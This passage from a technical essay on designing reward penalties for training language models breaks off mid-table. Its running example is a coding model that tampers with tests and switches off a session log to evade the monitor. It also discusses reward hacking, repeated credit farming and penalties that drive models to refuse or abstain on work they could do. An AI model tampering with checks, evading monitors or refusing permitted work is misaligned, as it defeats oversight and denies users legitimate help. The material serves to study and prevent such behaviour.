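In the earlier experiments, an agent had to cross a grid next to lava while its moves sometimes slipped in a random direction. Without slipping, a fairly small learned penalty consistently minimised failures. With more slipping, the learned penalty grew and the agent took a longer, safer path. In Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, a robot had to reach a goal without touching hazards, and contact ended the episode. Agents trained in the ordinary way, or with two constraint methods set to allow no violations, still failed relatively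 often. The learned penalty greatly reduced failures, but the agent earned less reward. In a version where contact did not end the episode, which the theory doesn't cover, the agent struggled to earn reward while avoiding hazards. Test tampering seldom ends a session, so this last result is probably the closest to the coding case.

The simple rule also fails on the four-state chain. If every step has a reward of −1, all values there lie between −2 and 0, so the rule sets a penalty of at most 2. The shortcut then averages −1.2, which is better than the careful route's −2. The rule accounts for the range of possible returns but not for C, the small difference in risk that makes a larger penalty necessary. Good results in the robot tasks therefore don't guarantee that the rule works where a shortcut fails only occasionally.

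### Comparing policies one state at a time

The Minmax penalty has to work for every possible task reward. A designer usually knows the task reward and wants a particular behaviour, which makes the problem easier. Haoqi Zhang and David Parkes studied this easier version in 2008 under the name *policy teaching*. The designer picks a target policy and looks for the smallest change to the rewards that makes that policy beat every alternative by some margin ε.

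There may be a great many alternatives. With ten states and three actions in each, a model that always acts the same way in the same state has 59,049 possible policies. Fortunately, the designer only has to check those that differ from the target in a *single* state, of which there are 20. With ρ for a policy's return, π† for the target and π†[s→a] for the target with its action in state s changed to a, the condition is

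$$\rho(\pi^\dagger) - \rho(\pi^\dagger[s \to a]) \;\ge\; \varepsilon \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and every other action } a.$$

It is enough to compare the target with policies that differ from it in one state. If no single change improves the target, then its action in each state is the best one, given that the model follows the target afterwards, which is the standard test of an optimal policy. Now take a rival that differs from the target in five states. Because the target is optimal, in at least one of those states, switching the rival to the target's action does not lower the rival's return. Repeating this step until only one difference remains gives a policy that trails the target by at least ε. No switch lowered the return, so the original rival also trails by at least ε. *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (2022) uses the same kind of switch in its proofs.

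The argument holds only if the target policy and its rivals visit every state, and in coding sessions they don't. Suppose the monitor catches all tampering while the session log is running and none when the log is off. The penalty for tampering is 1.2 if caught, and the time lost by switching off the log reduces reward by 0.05.

| Policy | Return |
|---|---|
| Works honestly throughout | 0.4 |
| Switches off the log, then works honestly | 0.35 |
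| Tampers with the log running | −0.2 |
| Would tamper if the log were off, but never switches it off | 0.4 |
| Switches off the log and tampers | 0.95 |

No single change to the honest policy raises its return, but two changes together raise it from 0.4 to 0.95. The margin ε reveals the problem, because the fourth policy earns the same return as the honest one when it should earn less. A designer who checked only the states that an honest model passes through would miss this. The comparison has to include the state with the log off, where tampering earns 1.0 and honest work earns 0.4. The monitor can't penalise anything in that state, so the remedy is a penalty of more than 0.55 for switching off the log.

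A designer can also set the penalties gradually. A proof in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) starts with a learner that picks among all actions at random. The designer gives the worst action the lowest possible reward and every other action the highest, and the learner stops choosing the worst one. The designer then does the same to the next-worst action, and so on until only the target action is left. The proof assumes that the designer can rank all the actions and that the learner adapts completely in each round. The Qwen Team follows a similar pattern when it adds newly discovered tricks to its monitor, but neither assumption is guaranteed to hold there.

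### Penalties that the model gets back

A penalty can be large, accurate and immediate and still deter nothing, if the model later recovers it. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell established the general case in 1999. Give each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and add to the reward for each move from s to s′ the payment

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over a session that runs from s₀ to s_N, the discounted payments cancel in pairs:

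$$\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\gamma^k\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{k+1}) - \Phi(s_k)\big) \;=\; \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the potential is zero at the end of every session, the total is −Φ(s₀). The model cannot influence where it starts, so every policy gets the same total and the best policy stays the best. Designers use such rewards, called *potential-based shaping*, to guide a learner without changing what it should learn. Using them in the 2016 boat race would have removed the reward for circling, since a boat that returned to the same position would have gained no potential.

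This property can cancel out a penalty. Suppose a designer scores the test files 0 if they are intact and −1 if they are altered, and rewards the model by the change in that score. With no discount, the model loses 1 when it alters the tests and gets 1 back when it restores them. If the software records the test result in between, the model keeps the full 1.0 for tampering and receives no net penalty. This would happen even if the monitor detected every act of tampering and the designer's logs recorded a penalty for each one.

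A penalty can become too small if the model earns part of it back by undoing the misbehaviour. If the penalty for tampering is 2 and restoring the files earns back 1.5, the net penalty is 0.5, which is below the reward gap of 0.6. The designer can avoid this by penalising the edit itself and giving no credit for undoing it, or by ending the session without returning any of the penalty if the tests are still altered. Under the second option, a model that restores the files still gets the 1.5 back, so this option works only if the result is computed from the files as they are at the end of the session.

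### What a list of known violations can guarantee

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues study whether a scoring rule can be safe against every policy a model could adopt. They compare a true reward, which captures what the designer wants, with a *proxy*, which training uses. The pair is *hackable* if some policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

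In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each room equally. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is also incomplete, but it never ranks a worse result above a better one. So an incomplete proxy can be safe, at least when each room is either cleaned or not.

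This safety disappears once policies can mix their behaviour freely. Skalse and colleagues showed that a proxy is then unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, apart from the trivial case in which one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. The return from a mixture of the best and worst policies rises steadily with the share of the best. If some other policy has the same true return as a mixture with 30 percent of the best, but the same proxy return as one with 50 percent, then a mixture with 40 percent has a higher true return than that policy but a lower proxy return. To rule this out, the two percentages must match for every policy, which makes the rankings identical. This argument covers policies that can pick a course at the start and stick to it, and a longer proof extends the result to those that choose afresh in each state.

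For the coding model, a blind spot such as the early exit makes the proxy hackable, but even a complete list of violations is not enough to make it unhackable. Suppose a perfectly enforced penalty of 1.2 leaves tampering at −0.2, while the true reward is 0.4 for honest work and 0 for both tampering and refusal. A model that works honestly a quarter of the time and tampers otherwise has a true return of 0.1 and a proxy return of 0.25 × 0.4 − 0.75 × 0.2, or −0.05. Refusing every task scores 0 on both, so it ranks above this mixture under the proxy but below it under the true reward. To remove the conflict, the designer would have to set the penalty so that tampering scores exactly the same as refusal, and even that works only if the two also have equal true reward.

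It is less clear how much this matters in practice. The definition counts any reversed pair, including pairs that training would never encounter, and does not measure how much the designer loses. In the example, honest work is still the best policy on both scores. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions are conservative and suggest looking for proxies that are safe with high probability or under limited optimisation. They also prove that for any finite set of policies, some non-trivial unhackable pair exists. But considering only policies that score well on the proxy does not solve the problem in general.

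A designer with a fixed list of courses of action can compare every pair on it, including the mixtures that matter most, and choose penalties that rank them correctly. If a later version of the model finds a new trick for passing the tests, those penalties may not rank it correctly, and the designer has to make the comparison again.

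## Keeping refusal and inaction from becoming the best option

A penalty large enough to deter tampering can also give honest work a negative expected payoff, because the monitor flags some honest attempts. The model then does best by refusing the task. A refusal gets a reward of 0 and is never flagged, so its net payoff stays at 0 however large the penalty weight λ is.

### The range of penalties that works

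Honest work has to beat both alternatives. With the monitor that flags 80 percent of tampering and 30 percent of honest attempts, the three options net

$$\text{honest: } 0.4 - 0.3\lambda \qquad \text{tampering: } 1.0 - 0.8\lambda \qquad \text{refusal: } 0$$

Honest work beats tampering only if λ is above 1.2, and it beats refusal only if λ is below 1.33. (Economists call the second requirement a participation constraint.) In general, λ has to satisfy

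$$\frac{\Delta}{t-f} \;<\; \lambda \;<\; \frac{R_C}{f}.$$

Such a λ exists only if the lower limit is below the upper one. With Δ written out as R_U − R_C, that condition simplifies to

$$\frac{f}{t} \;<\; \frac{R_C}{R_U}.$$

In the example, the false alarm rate is 37.5 percent of the detection rate, and honest work earns 40 percent of what tampering earns, so the condition barely holds. If the false alarm rate rose from 30 to 32 percent, no penalty would make honest work the best option.

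Even a penalty inside the range achieves little. At λ = 1.25, honest work scores 0.025 more than either tampering or refusal. With a KL weight of β = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, training would settle at 39 percent honest attempts and about 30 percent each of tampering and refusal. Cutting tampering to one case per thousand honest attempts would require λ = 2.6, about twice the upper limit. At that penalty, honest work would have a net reward of −0.38, and the model would refuse 98 percent of the time and rarely attempt a repair.

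A better monitor widens the range at both ends. If false alarms fall to 10 percent, any λ between 0.86 and 4 works, and a λ of 1.84 is enough to meet the stricter target.

### Paying for compliance

The designer can also raise the payoff of honest work with a *compliance credit*, κ. Suppose a check identifies honest attempts without error, and each one earns κ = 0.5. Honest work then nets 0.9 − 0.3λ, which beats tampering when λ is above 0.2 and beats refusal when λ is below 3.

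Such a reliable check would make the monitor unnecessary, so in practice a credit rewards a narrower step that the designer can verify. The credit's effect depends on which of the three options can earn it.

| Arrangement | λ must be above | λ must be below |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty alone | 1.2 | 1.33 |
| Credit of 0.5 for honest attempts only | 0.2 | 3 |
| Credit of 0.5 for honest attempts and tampering | 1.2 | 3 |
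| Credit of 0.5 for every unflagged output | 0.7 | 0.83 |
| Charge of 0.5 for refusing | 1.2 | 3 |

Credit that a model can also get by tampering still helps against refusal, but it does nothing against tampering. Giving credit whenever no flag is raised is the worst arrangement, because the model gets full credit every time it refuses. The earlier schedule, which gave 0.36 for no flag, has the same flaw, since the reward for refusing would be almost as high as the 0.4 for honest work.

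Penalizing refusal makes tampering more attractive on tasks that the model cannot do honestly. If honest attempts at some bug always fail, the designer would presumably prefer a refusal to a faked pass. Tampering beats an unpenalized refusal only while λ is below 1.25, but a refusal penalty of 0.5 raises that threshold to 1.875.

With the credit for honest attempts only, meeting the stricter target on tampering requires λ = 1.58, which is well inside the range. That would leave about 14 refusals per thousand honest attempts. To also reduce refusals to one per thousand, the designer needs a credit of about 0.67, with λ = 1.25.

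A credit can also be too large, even when the check behind it is perfect. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained language models to judge whether short Python programs were correct or buggy. The verdict "buggy" earned a reward r only if the model supplied an input on which the program failed, while "correct" always earned b. On a buggy program, the model could bluff by answering "correct" for a guaranteed b, or look for a failing input and succeed with probability p, for an expected reward of pr. Honest verdicts should therefore survive if pr exceeds b, and no run that met this condition ended in bluffing.

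But when pr was three times b, the two models called only 45 and 52 percent of the *correct* programs correct. No failing input exists for a correct program, so answering "buggy" earned no reward. The models had carried the habit over from programs where that answer was rewarded. When pr was twice b, both models recognised correct programs about as often as before training. Comparing rewards on a single prompt misses this effect, because a training step on one prompt changes behaviour on many others.

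### Design rules for penalising an agent's actions

*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) combines penalties with credits when training agents that act in many steps, such as an assistant that makes phone calls for its user. One reward channel scores the outcome of the whole task. The other checks each action against written rules, subtracting a penalty when an action breaks a rule and adding a credit when it meets an obligation, such as reading a file before changing it. The method scales the two channels separately before combining them, so that neither dominates.

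They draw four rules from their experiments:

- Penalise specific bad actions, never a lack of progress. The cheapest way to avoid unproductive steps is to take no steps.
- Keep the outcome reward as the main reason to act.
- Pair each penalty with a credit for the compliant action.
- Make sure that the model sometimes produces the compliant action already, and that the check is hard to fool.

The clearest evidence concerns the second rule. Li and Shi trained Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model, to prove theorems, with a penalty for each step that produced an error and no reward for a finished proof. Task success fell to zero in all three runs because, without a task reward, an honest attempt nets −λf and inaction nets 0, so any penalty favours inaction if there are any false alarms or honest mistakes. When they kept the penalty and added a credit for progress, two of three runs still collapsed,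 while the third reached full success. Three versions with credits and no penalty never collapsed.

Badly chosen rules can have the same effect. On a simulated airline help desk, general rules such as "confirm before calling" led the model to stop placing the risky calls within a few rounds of training. Rules taken from the airline's policies avoided this problem, but on average they did no better than the outcome reward alone.

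The fourth rule matters because a credit can only reinforce an action that the model tries. In one task, the model had to read an access file and request permission before writing to a protected file. It never read the access file, even when its instructions stated this requirement, so it never earned the credit for reading it. One scripted demonstration raised its success rate on new versions of the task to 100 percent.

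The main result comes from TerminalBench, a benchmark in which an agent types commands into a real computer system. Li and Shi trained Qwen3-4B on it five times with penalties for destructive commands and five times on the outcome alone. The penalised models committed 0.66 violations per episode, compared with 3.71 for the models trained on outcome alone. Task success was 0.097 with penalties and 0.122 without, a difference smaller than the spread between runs. The penalised models also took about 13 productive actions per episode, compared with 4, so inaction cannot explain the drop in violations.

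However, both versions failed about nine tasks in ten, and Li and Shi acknowledge that the result still needs to be confirmed with a more capable model. They also chose rules that do not determine whether the task succeeds. For such rules the reward gap is close to zero, so under the net payoff condition almost any penalty should work if the monitor is accurate. Test tampering has a gap of 0.6, and these runs do not show how large a penalty it needs.

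People wrote most of the rules by hand, although on one set of file-handling tasks, three general rules built from the tools' labels worked almost as well. Li works at Pine AI, whose assistant makes such calls. A coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the paper under the two researchers' direction. An independent replication would therefore be more useful than usual.

### Penalties that add up

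A model may face several penalties at once. In *RLNVR*, Krishnan and Evans (2025) trained a small model to write social media posts. Rewards were typically 0.1 to 0.8, based on similarity to posts that had done well on Bluesky, a social network. A single post could incur up to five penalties, for copying the prompt, sameness, repetition, stock patterns and empty answers. The model stopped writing original posts and copied familiar text instead, at one stage its own instructions. Krishnan and Evans cut the penalties by 60 to 75 percent and concluded that the largest possible total penalty should not exceed half of the typical reward.

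Krishnan and Evans report inconsistent penalty totals. The penalties they list add up to between 0.85 and 1.0, but they give 0.85 both as the total that caused the trouble and as the total after they cut it from 2.8. A total of 0.85 also breaks their own rule, since half of even the highest typical reward is 0.4. The episode is an observation from a prototype, so it cannot establish where the limit lies.

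The rule fails the net payoff test in the running example. Honest work earns 0.4, so the rule allows a penalty of at most 0.2, but deterring tampering takes more than 0.6 even with a perfect monitor. If the designer counts tampering's reward of 1.0 as the typical one, the limit rises to 0.5, which is still too low. If the limit is based on honest work's reward, a perfect monitor can deter only shortcuts that earn less than one and a half times as much as honest work.

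The rule does keep refusal from becoming a better option than honest work, because an honest attempt would keep half of its reward even if every such attempt drew the full penalty. So the rule keeps λ below its upper limit but doesn't ensure that λ exceeds the lower one. That may be enough for faults like repetition, which probably earn the model little. The rule also works in the running example once honest work earns a credit of 0.5, because it gives a λ of 0.45 (half of 0.9), and λ only has to exceed 0.2.

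The average deduction measures the burden on honest work better than the largest possible total does. Five checks that each deduct 0.5 and each flag 4 percent of honest attempts could take 2.5 off a single attempt, but on average they take off 0.1. A single check that deducts 0.2 from every honest attempt takes off twice as much on average.

### Credits that a model can collect repeatedly

Suppose the designer subtracts 0.2 from a model's reward for altering a test file and adds 0.3 for restoring it. The model gains 0.1 each time it does both. After five rounds it has gained 0.5, more than it would get for an honest repair, and it can keep going. If the monitor catches only 80 percent of the alterations, the average penalty falls to 0.16 and the gain per round rises to 0.14.

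Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998, when they trained a simulated bicycle to ride to a goal. They rewarded it for moving towards the goal but did not penalise it for moving away, so it rode in circles around its starting point and collected the reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal.

In a milder case from *RLVP*, Li and Shi gave the model credit for running tests and making edits in a software repair task far beyond its ability. By the end of two training runs, the model was running tests 7.6 and 12.9 times per episode, but it solved essentially no bugs in either run. Li and Shi regard the increased testing as better engineering discipline, and penalised habits such as repeating a failed command did become rarer. But they acknowledge that the credit accounts for part of the increase in testing.

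To stop the model from gaining reward by repeatedly committing and repairing violations, the expected penalty for a violation, λt, has to exceed the credit for repairing it. (As before, the penalty minus the credit must also exceed the reward gap to deter tampering.) A simpler way to prevent this repetition is to give each credit at most once per session.

For progress towards a goal, potential-based shaping also closes the loop, since the bicycle's circles would then have earned nothing.

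### When "I don't know" is the right answer

On factual questions, the designer may want a model to refuse rather than guess. Language models often give plausible but false answers (hallucinations), and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual scoring encourages them. If a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, a guess never scores worse than a refusal and may score better. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed grade answers only as right or wrong.

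Now let a wrong answer cost λ and "I don't know" score 0. A model whose answer has probability c of being right expects c − λ(1 − c) from giving it. Answering pays only if

$$c \;>\; \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}, \qquad\text{so a threshold of } c \text{ needs } \lambda = \frac{c}{1-c}.$$

A threshold of 0.75 needs a penalty of 3, and a threshold of 0.9 needs 9. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for the threshold of 0.75, but their formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would set the threshold at two thirds.) The formula also gives a reason not to penalise failed repairs in the coding task, since a penalty of 1 for each failure would make refusal the better choice for any bug that the model has less than an even chance of fixing.

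Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the threshold in the question, but telling a model about the penalty may not be enough. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 leading models of the time that they would lose between 1 and 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained on less than 1 percent of questions, and the size of the penalty made little difference.

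Mohamadi and colleagues then used the penalty to train versions of Qwen3.5-4B on competition mathematics, with different values of λ. The last two columns below, calculated from their results, show the score per 100 questions when a wrong answer loses 1 point or 10 points.

| λ in training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score at cost 1 | Score at cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% | 77 | −25 |
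| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% | 81 | 25 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.75% | 34.4% | 60 | 35 |

A penalty of 1 nearly halved wrong answers and lowered correct ones by one point. Raising it from 1 to 10 removed another 3.5 points of wrong answers but lost almost 25 points of correct ones, which is worthwhile only if an error does as much harm as seven correct answers do good. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that a fixed penalty gives only one such trade-off, so if the harm from errors changes, developers generally have to retrain the model or choose another. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model with the penalty stated in its prompt, but changing the penalty had only a weak effect.

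Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, found a better trade-off on questions where the model could consult retrieved documents. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Training reduced its rate of wrong answers on CRAG, a question-answering benchmark, from 43.5 to 19.4 percent. A version whose reward treated abstaining as an error was right slightly more often (60.3 percent against 56.6) but wrong about twice as often (39.5 percent against 19.4).

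This reward sets the threshold at 0.5 for every question. *TIAR* (2026) criticises that and proposes an abstention reward that falls from 1, when all the model's attempts at a question fail, to −1, when all succeed. But at a success rate of one half, the proposed reward and the expected reward for answering are both 0. The threshold therefore stays at 0.5, and only the strength of the incentive on either side of it changes.

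High penalties can make a model abstain from everything. This happened when Mohamadi and colleagues trained a smaller model on logic puzzles with a penalty of λ = 20. At λ = 10, abstention on easy puzzles rose to 97 percent around step 80, then fell back to 10 percent by step 300.

*Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how a model can learn to abstain even on questions it could answer. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses 3 (λ = 3), and the model has a 90 percent chance of answering correctly on half of the training questions and a 20 percent chance on the other half. Answering an easy question then earns 0.6 on average, and answering a hard one loses 2.2. The best policy is to answer only the easy half. But if training at first changes the model's general readiness to answer, the average loss of 0.8 across all questions pushes that readiness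 down for both halves.

The model may then be unable to recover for a long time. Let a be the probability that it answers, v the log-odds of a, v₀ the starting value of v, and g the average gain from answering. Under a KL penalty of weight β, the training signal on v is

$$a(1-a)\,\big[\,g - \beta\,(v - v_0)\,\big].$$

The first factor multiplies both the reward and the pull back towards the starting model. When a falls to 0.001, both shrink to about a thousandth. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from a negative value towards zero, so the training curve seems to show improvement.

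Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions. On 500 questions that the model could answer, the median probability that it would answer fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps in all three runs. When they forced it to answer, it was still right 94 to 97 percent of the time. In control runs, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, and the median stayed at 1.000. In a single run with the 7B version, the probability of answering fell just as quickly and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

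They had built the mixture so that answering everything would lose points, and the model had to choose between answering and refusing with its first token. Ordinary refusals in free text may behave differently. Wei and colleagues' Llama model, by contrast, began with slightly more right answers than wrong ones on CRAG, so answering everything would not have lost points overall with a penalty of 1.

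An alternative is to remove abstention from training. The model always answers and states its confidence, and whoever deploys it withholds answers whose confidence is below a chosen threshold. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained models on a reward for correctness plus a *Brier score*, which falls as the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong) grows. Che and colleagues show why the reward for correctness is needed. With the Brier score alone, a model that is right 30 percent of the time and says so averages 0.79 out of 1, but it could score 1 by answering wrongly on purpose and reporting zero confidence. With any weight above 1 on correctness, a better answer earns more reward at every level of confidence.

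With a weight of 2, Che and colleagues' small model answered about 80 percent of questions, up from 47 percent, and its accuracy rose from 43 to 69 percent. But they read its confidence from its internal activations, and stated confidence may be less reliable. In Mohamadi and colleagues' mathematics experiments, whenever errors carried a penalty, models trained to abstain scored higher than a model trained to state its confidence.

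A designer who keeps abstention as an option can check before training whether the model might collapse into always abstaining. This is possible if the starting model's average accuracy on the training questions is below λ/(1 + λ), because answering every question would then lose points overall. But collapse is not certain. At λ = 10 the threshold is 91 percent, and the mathematics model reached 88.6 percent without a penalty, yet the model trained at that λ still answered about two thirds of the questions.

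## Fixed penalties and constraints with an adjustable price

To calculate λ, designers need the reward gap, which they rarely know in advance. They can instead set a limit on how often the undesired behaviour may occur and have the training algorithm adjust λ to keep the behaviour within that limit.

### A limit instead of a weight

Eitan Altman's 1999 book on *constrained Markov decision processes* gives the standard form of the problem. A Markov decision process describes a task by its states, its actions, the probabilities of moving between states and the rewards. The constrained version adds a cost for actions and a limit d on the expected total cost. With J_R(π) for the expected return of a policy π and J_C(π) for its expected total cost, the problem is

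$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d.$$

If a session with tampering counts as 1 and any other session counts as 0, J_C is the share of sessions with tampering. A limit of 0.1 then allows tampering in up to one session in ten.

To train a model on this problem, the designer combines the two quantities in a *Lagrangian*:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

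Training changes the policy to raise L and changes λ to lower it. While λ stays fixed, λd is the same for every policy, so the policy faces an ordinary penalty of λ per violation. The difference is that λ now changes too. After each round, the training code measures the violation rate in the latest samples, Ĵ_C, and sets

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat J_C - d)\big),$$

where η is a step size. So λ rises while violations exceed the limit and falls while they are below it. With a limit of 10 percent, a measured rate of 30 percent and η = 0.5, λ rises by 0.1.

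The right value of λ, written λ*, is the price of the limit, meaning the reward given up per unit of violation avoided. In the running example, with a perfect monitor, the best policy under a limit d tampers in a share d of sessions and works honestly in the rest, so it earns 0.4 + 0.6d. Tightening the limit from 10 to 9 percent lowers that reward from 0.46 to 0.454. This gives up 0.006 of reward to avoid 0.01 of violation, so λ* is 0.6, the gap in reward between tampering and honest work. In a real task with many kinds of session, nobody knows λ* beforehand, and the update has to find it.

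*Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead trains a group of agents once, then sets the price, λ, by hand to a range of values and records the reward and cost at each. This shows the designer how reward trades off against cost without retraining, but it requires agents that store separate estimates of future reward and future cost, which language models usually don't.

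### Exact penalties under a zero limit

For tampering, a designer would presumably choose a limit of zero, and then a fixed penalty is enough. Let π* be the best policy that never violates, and λ* the price at a limit of zero. Under a penalty of λ*, no policy scores higher than π*. A larger λ takes strictly more from every policy that sometimes violates and nothing from π*:

$$J_R(\pi) - \lambda J_C(\pi) \;<\; J_R(\pi) - \lambda^* J_C(\pi) \;\le\; J_R(\pi^*) \qquad \text{whenever } J_C(\pi) > 0.$$

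Any fixed λ above the price therefore gives the constrained optimum. Mathematicians call such a penalty *exact*. In the example, penalties of 0.61 and 61 both lead to honest work, whose reward stays at 0.4. The finite penalty of Massiani and colleagues uses the same idea. With an accurate monitor, setting λ further above the price does not change the best policy, because the violation rate cannot go below zero.

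An adjustable price, λ, works badly when the limit on misbehaviour is zero. The measured rate can't go below zero, so λ can never fall, and every false alarm raises it permanently. A limit slightly above zero avoids this.

### Where no fixed penalty reaches the limit

Limits well above zero make more sense for behaviour that is sometimes right, such as refusing a task. But the running example shows the difficulty most simply, so suppose the designer tolerates tampering in 10 percent of sessions. A policy that tampers in a share p of them scores

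$$p\,(1.0 - \lambda) + (1-p)\,0.4 \;=\; 0.4 + (0.6 - \lambda)\,p.$$

This is a straight line in p, so the best p lies at one end or the other.

| Policy | Share that tampers | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Best at λ = 0.59 | 100% | 1.0 |
| Best at λ = 0.60 | any share | 0.4 to 1.0 |
| Best at λ = 0.61 | 0% | 0.4 |
| Best within the limit | 10% | 0.46 |

At λ = 0.60 every mixture earns the same net reward, so nothing keeps the policy at 10 percent.

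The jump is less abrupt if tasks differ. With reward gaps spread evenly from 0 to 1, a fixed λ of 0.9 would leave tampering only on the tenth of tasks with the largest gaps, which is exactly the limit. A KL penalty also smooths the jump. With β = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, raising λ from 0.82 to 0.83 lowers tampering from 10 percent to 9.1 percent. With β = 0.01, an increase of the same size lowers tampering from 10 percent to about 4 percent.

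*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) derives the general rule that, as λ increases, the average cost falls at a rate equal to its variance divided by β. In the paper's experiment, a policy chose between two stored responses to each prompt. It had to be as safe as possible while keeping its average helpfulness score above a minimum. The starting policy fell short of the minimum by 0.2394, and the trained policy by 0.0006. Both figures come from learned scoring models, so they don't show that people would find the responses helpful.

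Even when a suitable fixed penalty exists, finding it can take many training runs. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, trained a small classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70 percent. They tried 20 penalty weights spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest weights gave an average of 54 percent or less, and the other six gave 75 percent or more. They then used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for an adjustable λ, and 15 of them reached the target. Accuracy was 84 percent at the target, compared with 74 percent for the penalty weight that came closest.

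Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search between 1 and 2.15 might find a penalty weight that works. Their result is that a designer has to choose the penalty weight more precisely than the step size, because a poor step size usually only delays the right answer, while a poor penalty weight gives a different one.

### Why the price oscillates

Suppose the coding model switches completely to whichever output scores higher at the current λ. Training starts at λ = 0 with η = 0.01 and a limit of 10 percent. At first the model tampers in every session, so the rate exceeds the limit by 0.9 and λ rises by 0.009 per round. After 67 rounds λ passes 0.6 and tampering stops. λ then falls by 0.001 per round until it drops below 0.6, when tampering returns for one round and pushes λ back up. From then on, the model tampers throughout about one round in ten and not at all in the others. The tampering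 rate averages 10 percent across rounds, which meets the limit, but the finished model tampers either always or never, depending on the round in which training stops.

A model that changes gradually can oscillate too. While it tampers in more than 10 percent of sessions, λ keeps rising, even past 0.6. By the time the rate is down to 10 percent, λ is too high and pushes the rate lower still. λ then falls until the rate is back up to 10 percent, by which point λ is too low.

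The textbook answer is averaging, in which the designer keeps the successive versions of the model and draws one at random for each task. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2024) explains that the standard guarantees cover the average of the versions, not the last one. But storing and serving dozens of versions of a large model is expensive, and averaging their weights into one network does not average their behaviour.

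*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) avoids averaging by subtracting λ · max(0, J_C − d), a penalty with a fixed λ that is zero when the average cost J_C is within the limit d. With λ = 1 and a limit of 10 percent, a policy scores 0.46 if it tampers 10 percent of the time, 0.42 if it tampers 20 percent of the time, and 0.4 if it never tampers. The penalty is therefore exact for a limit above zero. However, a single tampering output is penalized by 1 when the measured rate is above 10 percent and not at all when it is below, so a policy that reacts strongly could still swing back and forth across the limit.

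Damping is another remedy. A *PI controller* (proportional-integral) adds to λ a second term, proportional to the current excess over the limit. Suppose the limit is 10 percent tampering, λ has reached 0.6 and the factor on the second term is 1. At 20 percent tampering the total penalty is 0.7, which makes tampering less attractive than honest work. At 5 percent it is 0.55, which makes tampering more attractive, so the mixture at 10 percent is now stable. Ramirez and colleagues tested this method on a one-variable problem where no fixed penalty works and the plain update does not converge. With enough damping, it found the right solution at every limit they tried. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) claims to prove that a similar update makes the last version of a language model converge, without averaging.

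### Language models trained to a limit

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied the method to language models. They asked crowdworkers to rank pairs of responses separately for helpfulness and for harmlessness, and trained a reward model on the first ranking and a cost model on the second. They then trained Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, to maximise reward while adjusting λ to keep the average cost below a limit. After three rounds, the share of harmful responses on their test prompts fell from 53.08 to 2.45 percent, and human judges rated the model more helpful.

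That fall can't be attributed to the adjustable λ alone, because each round also used new prompts and newly trained scoring models, and the team added deliberate attacks from the second round on. In a separate, more direct test of λ, Dai and colleagues trained with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. The two lowest and three highest improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of the adjustable version, as judged by GPT-4.

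Moskovitz and colleagues used limits to address a different problem, which is that a learned score tracks quality only up to a point, then keeps rising while quality falls. They trained GPT-2, a small model, to continue everyday conversations, with one score for resemblance to a reference reply and another for matching its intent. They required each score to reach its turning point, and in some versions not to pass it. The turning points shifted when the two scores were considered together, so a designer could not measure each in isolation. Finding them took either several training runs or a search during a single run, with repeated checks against a separate quality measure. That measure was an average of automatic text metrics, so the study provides little evidence about human judgements.

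*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reimplemented the method and found that the function used to keep λ between −1 and 1 also made λ change more slowly, so it stayed high for too long after the model had met the constraint. The reimplementation instead clipped λ at those bounds.

More recent work sets the limit as a rate, which is easier to interpret than an average score. In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) count each violation as 1 and adapt the multiplier to GRPO by scaling rewards and violations separately. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to plan a car's path, allowing at most 1 percent of plans to cause a collision, leave the drivable area or go the wrong way. The composite score below runs from 0 to 1.

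| Training, measured on difficult real scenes | Stays in drivable area | Composite score |
|---|---|---|
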